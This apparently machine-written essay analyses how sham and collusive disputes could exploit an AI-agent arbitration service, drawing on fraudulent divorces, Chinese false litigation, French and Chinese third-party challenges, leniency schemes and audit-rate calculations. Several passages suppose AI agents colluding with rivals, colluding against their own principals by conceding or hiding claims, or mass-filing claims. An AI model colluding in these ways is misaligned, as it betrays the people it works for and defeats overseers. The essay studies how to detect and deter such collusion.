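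A similar fraud used two neighbouring houses in Southall. The National Archives' *Grasso v Naik (twenty-one irregular divorces)* covers petitions from 2006 to 2015. The legal blog suesspiciousminds' *21 fraudulent divorces* quotes the findings of a handwriting expert who examined 15 of the 21 files. In nine, she found conclusive support for the view that one man, a disbarred barrister, had written on both spouses' papers. At least one petitioner's signature was forged, so the fraud was not simply collusion between spouses.

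The barrister's side argued that no law stops people from using the same address for many petitions. That may be true, but nobody claimed that the spouses had lived there. A shared address is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove fraud.

Family Law's *Centralised divorce processing by this time next year* describes the planned response to the Maidenhead fraud. A central office would handle petitions, applicants would sign statements of truth, and staff would eventually search for addresses used in earlier divorces.

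Chinese prosecutors have found similar patterns. China Daily's *New forms of false litigation a big concern* (2026) reports that 66 supposed employees sued one department store in Henan over two years and won every case. Another 61 had already won in labour arbitration. Prosecutors concluded that the claims were fabricated and found thousands of similar leads elsewhere. In Beijing, a group invented 89 loans and used court-approved mediation agreements to withdraw money from housing funds. Prosecutors handled 3,186 false-litigation cases in the first half of 2026, 18.6% fewer than a year earlier. They see the drop as a sign of progress, but better concealment would also lower the count.

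Software could check every new claim for shared owners, bank accounts and signing keys. But Stone's index of rulings doesn't list the parties, so an overseer couldn't use it to find two firms that kept suing each other. The software would also need to ignore innocent links, such as two bakeries that bought their agents from the same vendor.

### Letting outsiders reopen a case

French law lets an outsider ask a court to withdraw or change a judgment in the outsider's favour, as French Business Law's *Article 582 of the French Code of civil procedure* explains. Under Article 583, anyone with an interest in the judgment can bring this challenge if they were neither a party nor represented. A party's creditors can also bring it if the judgment defrauded them or they have arguments of their own.

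According to French Business Law's *Article 586 of the French Code of civil procedure*, an outsider usually has 30 years to challenge a judgment, but only two months after receiving a notice that clearly explains the deadline. There is no deadline if an opponent produces the judgment against the outsider in another case. French Business Law's *Article 590 of the French Code of civil procedure* allows the judge to suspend enforcement while the challenge is pending.

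A successful challenge removes only the parts of a judgment that harm the outsider. According to French Business Law's *Article 591 of the French Code of civil procedure*, the original judgment still binds the two parties. In the bakers' case, the $40 refund would stand, but the bakers couldn't use the ruling against the mill. The mill wouldn't have to monitor every case, because it could wait until a bakery cited the ruling. The French rules concern a judgment's effect on an outsider's rights, so a dispute service would need to specify that citing a ruling as precedent also counts as harm.

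China introduced a similar suit in 2012. An outsider who missed the original case through no fault of its own has six months from learning of the harm to ask the court to change or revoke the result. The suit also covers mediated settlements. In *第三人撤销之诉的原告适格*, a study of who may bring the suit, Wu (2014) explains that lawmakers wanted to help victims of sham lawsuits but placed the suit in an article that could make it hard to use. Ordinary creditors, who are common victims of invented debts, don't clearly qualify. Wu suggests admitting them through provisions of contract and civil law.

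There seems to be no good count of how many shams these suits have undone. Liu (2026), in *Research on the Dilemmas and Integration of the Action for Remedy*, finds that China's three overlapping remedies for outsiders respond to a real need but weaken the authority of judgments and waste court time. A losing party's ally could use such a suit to reopen an honest case. Requiring a deposit, refunded to successful challengers, would discourage this.

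A later judge can also re-examine the earlier ruling without waiting for an outsider to sue. Mondaq describes a patent dispute in which China's Supreme People's Court noticed that an earlier copyright judgment had affected the result. The court reopened the copyright case and found that the parties had staged it to influence the patent dispute. The bakers did something very similar. Stone's draft lets a later arbitrator distinguish a suspicious ruling but gives them no power to reopen it.

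### Rewarding the first to confess

Idowu and colleagues sort human measures against collusion into five groups and propose an AI version of each. Their work is conceptual, and they did not test the full set.

- **Sanctions** include fines and bans. A platform could lower an agent's reward, take away its tools or exclude it from valuable deals.
- **Leniency and whistleblowing** reward insiders who report collusion. The first agent to hand over its logs could escape punishment.
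- **Monitoring and auditing** look for suspicious patterns. Separate agents could watch messages and prices, with some audits chosen at random.
- **Market design** makes collusion harder to maintain. A platform could hide rivals' moves, delay information or keep changing who deals with whom.
- **Governance** keeps overseers independent. The team that runs the agents should not also control the test for collusion.

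Leniency has a good record against human cartels. Idowu and colleagues recount that MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing the European truck cartel, while the other companies paid €2.93 billion. Members who report earlier should receive more leniency than those who report later, so that each has a reason to report quickly.

An invented example shows why this can work. Two firms each gain $50 from a sham if nobody discovers it and lose $5,000 if it is discovered. Auditors would catch them 0.6% of the time. Keeping quiet is worth about $20 to each firm on average, while confessing earns nothing but avoids the penalty. If a firm thinks its partner has even a 0.4% chance of confessing first, it does better by confessing itself.

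Leniency works only if the two firms are separate, because if one company controls both sides, there is no other firm to confess. It is therefore better suited to a cartel's tribunal than to a sham case in which one company sues itself. Two copies of the same model might also be unusually confident about what the other would do, though this is speculation.

Idowu and colleagues identify further difficulties. Agents could falsely report competitors, or take turns colluding and confessing to collect rewards. An agent that had learned to collude without representing its behaviour as collusion might have nothing to confess. Partners could also punish an informer later. Idowu and colleagues describe a proposal by Banerjee (2023) to address retaliation in pricing. The first firm to cut its price gets a revenue guarantee that pays out only if the others respond by cutting theirs, so it costs nothing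 if they don't.

A tribunal could make a similar promise. If a cartel's arbitrator fined a member for selling too cheaply, a public authority could refund the fine to a member that reported the cartel. The authority would have to verify that the cartel existed, because two firms could otherwise invent one to collect refunds.

Identity is the hardest problem, because a developer can copy an agent, alter it slightly or rename it at almost no cost. Idowu and colleagues ask whether a sanctioned "Model A" becomes a new agent after a 1% change to its parameters. If the firms in the example could abandon their old identities and lose only a $100 deposit, keeping quiet would be worth about $49. Each would confess only if it thought its partner was at least 33% likely to confess first.

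One solution is to penalize the principal instead of the agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a registry that links every AI agent to an identified legal person, so a renamed agent would still have the same owner. The paper lists testing the system in practice as an open question. A registry would also need to identify the people behind shell companies. Companies are legal persons too, including the 21 core companies in the Russian Laundromat, and registering new ones is a familiar way for people to change their own identity.

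### How many disputes to audit

An audit doesn't have to catch every sham if the penalty is large enough. Let *G* be the gain from an undetected sham, *L* the loss if someone catches it, and *c* the chance that an audit recognises a sham. A service that audits a share *q* of cases catches a sham with probability *q* × *c*. Cheating stops being profitable when:

*q* ≥ *G* / (*c* × (*G* + *L*))

If a sham earns the colluder $50 when missed and costs it $5,000 when caught, and an audit catches 60% of shams, the service has to audit 50 / (0.6 × 5,050), or 1.7% of cases. If the colluder can take a new identity and lose only a $100 deposit, the service has to audit 56%. The figures below assume that each audit costs $20.

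| Loss if caught | Share of cases to audit | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 1.7% | $0.33 |
| $1,600 | 5.1% | $1.01 |
| $500 | 15% | $3.03 |
| $100 | 56% | $11.11 |
| Nothing | No share is enough | |

The last row describes Stone's draft, which sets no penalty for a sham uncovered later. Even if the service audited every case, it would miss 40% of shams, and those behind the rest would lose nothing.

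The 60% catch rate is also optimistic if auditors only reread the file. If they recognised one sham in 20, the service would need to audit 20% of cases even with a $5,000 penalty. Idowu and colleagues suggest that auditors could replay events under changed conditions. For example, an auditor could give the selling bakery's agent the same claim from an unrelated buyer and see whether it still gave in. The auditor would need access to the agent, which its owner might reasonably resist.

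The gain from a sham dispute may also be much larger than the amount in dispute. If the bakers' ruling were worth $2,000 in later claims against the mill, deterring the sham would require auditing 48% of cases, with the same $5,000 penalty and 60% catch rate. Limiting the uses of an uncontested ruling would be cheaper than auditing that many cases.

Heavy penalties also hurt honest people. If the penalty were $5,000, the audit rate 1.7%, and one in 100 audited honest claims wrongly condemned, honest claimants would lose an average of about 85 cents per claim. But the whole loss would fall on the few wrongly condemned, such as a bakery charged $5,000 over a $40 refund. The bakery should have a right to a human hearing before it pays.

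### Should everyone be able to read the rulings?

Publication helps outsiders notice a case that affects them. According to the New Law Journal, neighbours sent the Queen's Proctor more tips once local newspapers began listing English divorces. The mill could likewise search published rulings for any on its own contract.

Publishing rulings can also help a cartel. Idowu and colleagues point out that openness makes corruption harder but lets companies monitor each other's prices. A ruling about an unpaid flour invoice might reveal a secret discount to every other mill. Rivals that had no part in the dispute would then retaliate against a member that had undercut the agreed price.

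Delaying publication wouldn't be enough to stop a patient cartel. In the earlier two-firm example, each firm had to value next period's profit at 53% or more of today's to sustain collusion. If each period is a month and rivals discover cheating only after a year, that threshold rises to 95%. A firm that values profit a year away at 90% of today's values profit a month away at about 99%, so it could still collude.

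Published rulings should include what outsiders need and leave out what rivals would use. The mill needs to know which clause the arbitrator interpreted, how the arbitrator read it, and whether anyone contested the claim, but not the price of the sacks. An independent overseer should see the whole file, including prices and who owns each party. Limiting what is published would keep the information from the rest of the cartel, though the two firms in a case could still learn about each other through the evidence.

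Confidentiality has a drawback here too. A shopper who suspects that prices are too high might learn something useful from an invoice if it were published. If only one overseer can see it, the public has to trust that overseer to check it.

### The bakers' claim, step by step

Suppose the bakers bring their sham claim under the September 2026 version of Stone's draft. They own separate companies, the sacks did arrive at eight, and the selling bakery doesn't answer the claim.

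| Step | What happens | Would it notice the sham? |
|---|---|---|
| Filing | Software checks that the type of claim matches the evidence. An ambiguous term is a valid reason for arbitration. | No |
| Choice of judges | A random draw picks the panel. | No. The bakers don't need a friendly judge. |
| Evidence | Only the buying bakery submits any. | Only if an arbitrator asks why nobody is defending |
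| Earlier rulings | The panel looks for rulings on similar contracts and finds none. | No, though an earlier win by the mill would be an obstacle |
| Payment | The service checks the recipient against sanctions lists. | No |
| Verification | Software confirms the signatures and the record. | No |
| Appeal | Either bakery can appeal, and neither does. | No |
| Random audit | A second panel may review a sample of rulings. | Perhaps, if it looks beyond the file |
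| Reputation | The service logs each party's history but doesn't use it yet. | No |

None of the required steps would reliably expose the sham. An alert arbitrator might notice it, but the draft contains no instruction for arbitrators to investigate an unanswered claim, and the audit is only a suggestion.

The payment step would be the easiest to improve. Every recipient must already pass a sanctions check, so the service has to know who is getting the money. It could then also check whether the two sides have the same owner. That would catch a company suing itself, but not the two independent bakeries.

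### Should only principals be able to file?

The draft's rule that only principals may file is worth keeping. Without it, an agent that has learned that uncontested claims succeed could file hundreds of them overnight. The rule also identifies a person or company to punish, which matters because punishing an agent has no useful effect if its developer can replace it.

The rule does little against instructed collusion, because the bakers would willingly sign the claim themselves. A company that receives 300 warnings a month from its agents may also want an AI delegate to file claims for it, which the draft doesn't forbid. If AI delegates were banned, employees would probably approve claims without reading them. A better rule would allow AI delegates for small claims but prevent those rulings from influencing later cases until a named person had reviewed them.

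A larger problem is that the rule covers only filing. An agent can collude against its own principal without filing anything, by failing to send a warning, leaving a claim unanswered or accepting a poor settlement. The principal's consent matters at least as much when an agent gives something up as when it files. For small amounts, a weekly list of abandoned and conceded claims would be more practical than a signature for each one.

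Restricting claims to the two principals also excludes the mill. Courts have good reason to limit standing, the right to bring a case or be heard in it, because otherwise anyone could interfere in a private quarrel. But instead of full standing, the mill needs only a chance to comment before a ruling affects its own contracts and a right to challenge the ruling if someone cites it.

### Changes to the draft

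The following changes would address most of these gaps. The costs are rough estimates, and no service has tried the changes together.

| Change | Speed | Money | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| An uncontested ruling settles the payment but doesn't count as a precedent. | No delay | Later panels have to decide some questions again. | None |
| Both principals sign a statement that they are independent and haven't agreed on the result. | Seconds | Almost nothing | Little |
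| The service checks for common owners before it pays. | Perhaps a day for a new company, then seconds | A registration cost for each company | The service learns who owns its users. |
| The writer of the contract gets notice and 14 days to comment before a ruling becomes a precedent. | Payment isn't delayed, but the precedent is. | Someone has to read the notices. | The writer learns which clause is in dispute, but not the price. |
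| An outsider can reopen a ruling that an opponent cites against it. | Some later cases take longer. | A deposit, refunded if the challenge succeeds | The outsider sees part of the original evidence. |
| An official opponent argues if nobody else does and the ruling would become a precedent. | Days or weeks for the precedent | A fee on all cases | The opponent sees the whole file. |
| An outside auditor checks 5% of cases, with a penalty of about $1,600 for a sham. | None for most cases | About $1 a case, plus deposits | Auditors see files and may test agents. |
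| Parties disclose any payment for withdrawing a claim. | Minutes | Little | An overseer sees related contracts. |

The first change should come before the others because it needs almost no resources and removes most of what the bakers hoped to gain. They could respond by staging a weak defence, so that the ruling no longer counted as uncontested. The signed statement would then be useful, like the certificates that some bidders for public contracts have to sign. Idowu and colleagues explain that these certificates don't prevent secret talks but make it easier to prosecute anyone who lied. Notifying the mill would also bring in a real opponent, who would have no reason to put up a weak defence.

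The official opponent is harder to justify, because few cases will need one if uncontested rulings don't become precedents and the mill receives notice. An opponent would be most useful where the losers are too scattered to respond, such as the 499 bakeries that keep paying an unlawful surcharge after the first one withdraws its claim.

The draft currently makes that withdrawal slightly cheaper, because a bakery that drops a $200 claim before the evidence stage recovers 75% of its $20 filing fee. The service doesn't ask why the bakery withdrew. Disclosure would let an overseer see that the mill had paid $5,000 to end a $200 claim. The mill could still hide the payment in next year's flour contract, so the overseer would need to see that contract too. Many companies would object to sharing such contracts more than to any other item on the list.

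These changes would do least against a cartel's tribunal. Suppose two mills disguise their price agreement as a guarantee to each other, and one breaches it. The mills have separate owners, the breach is genuine and the claim is contested, so the ownership check and the official opponent would reveal nothing wrong. An overseer might notice that competitors kept buying small amounts from each other under the same guarantee, but the best chance of proving the agreement would be a report from one of the mills.
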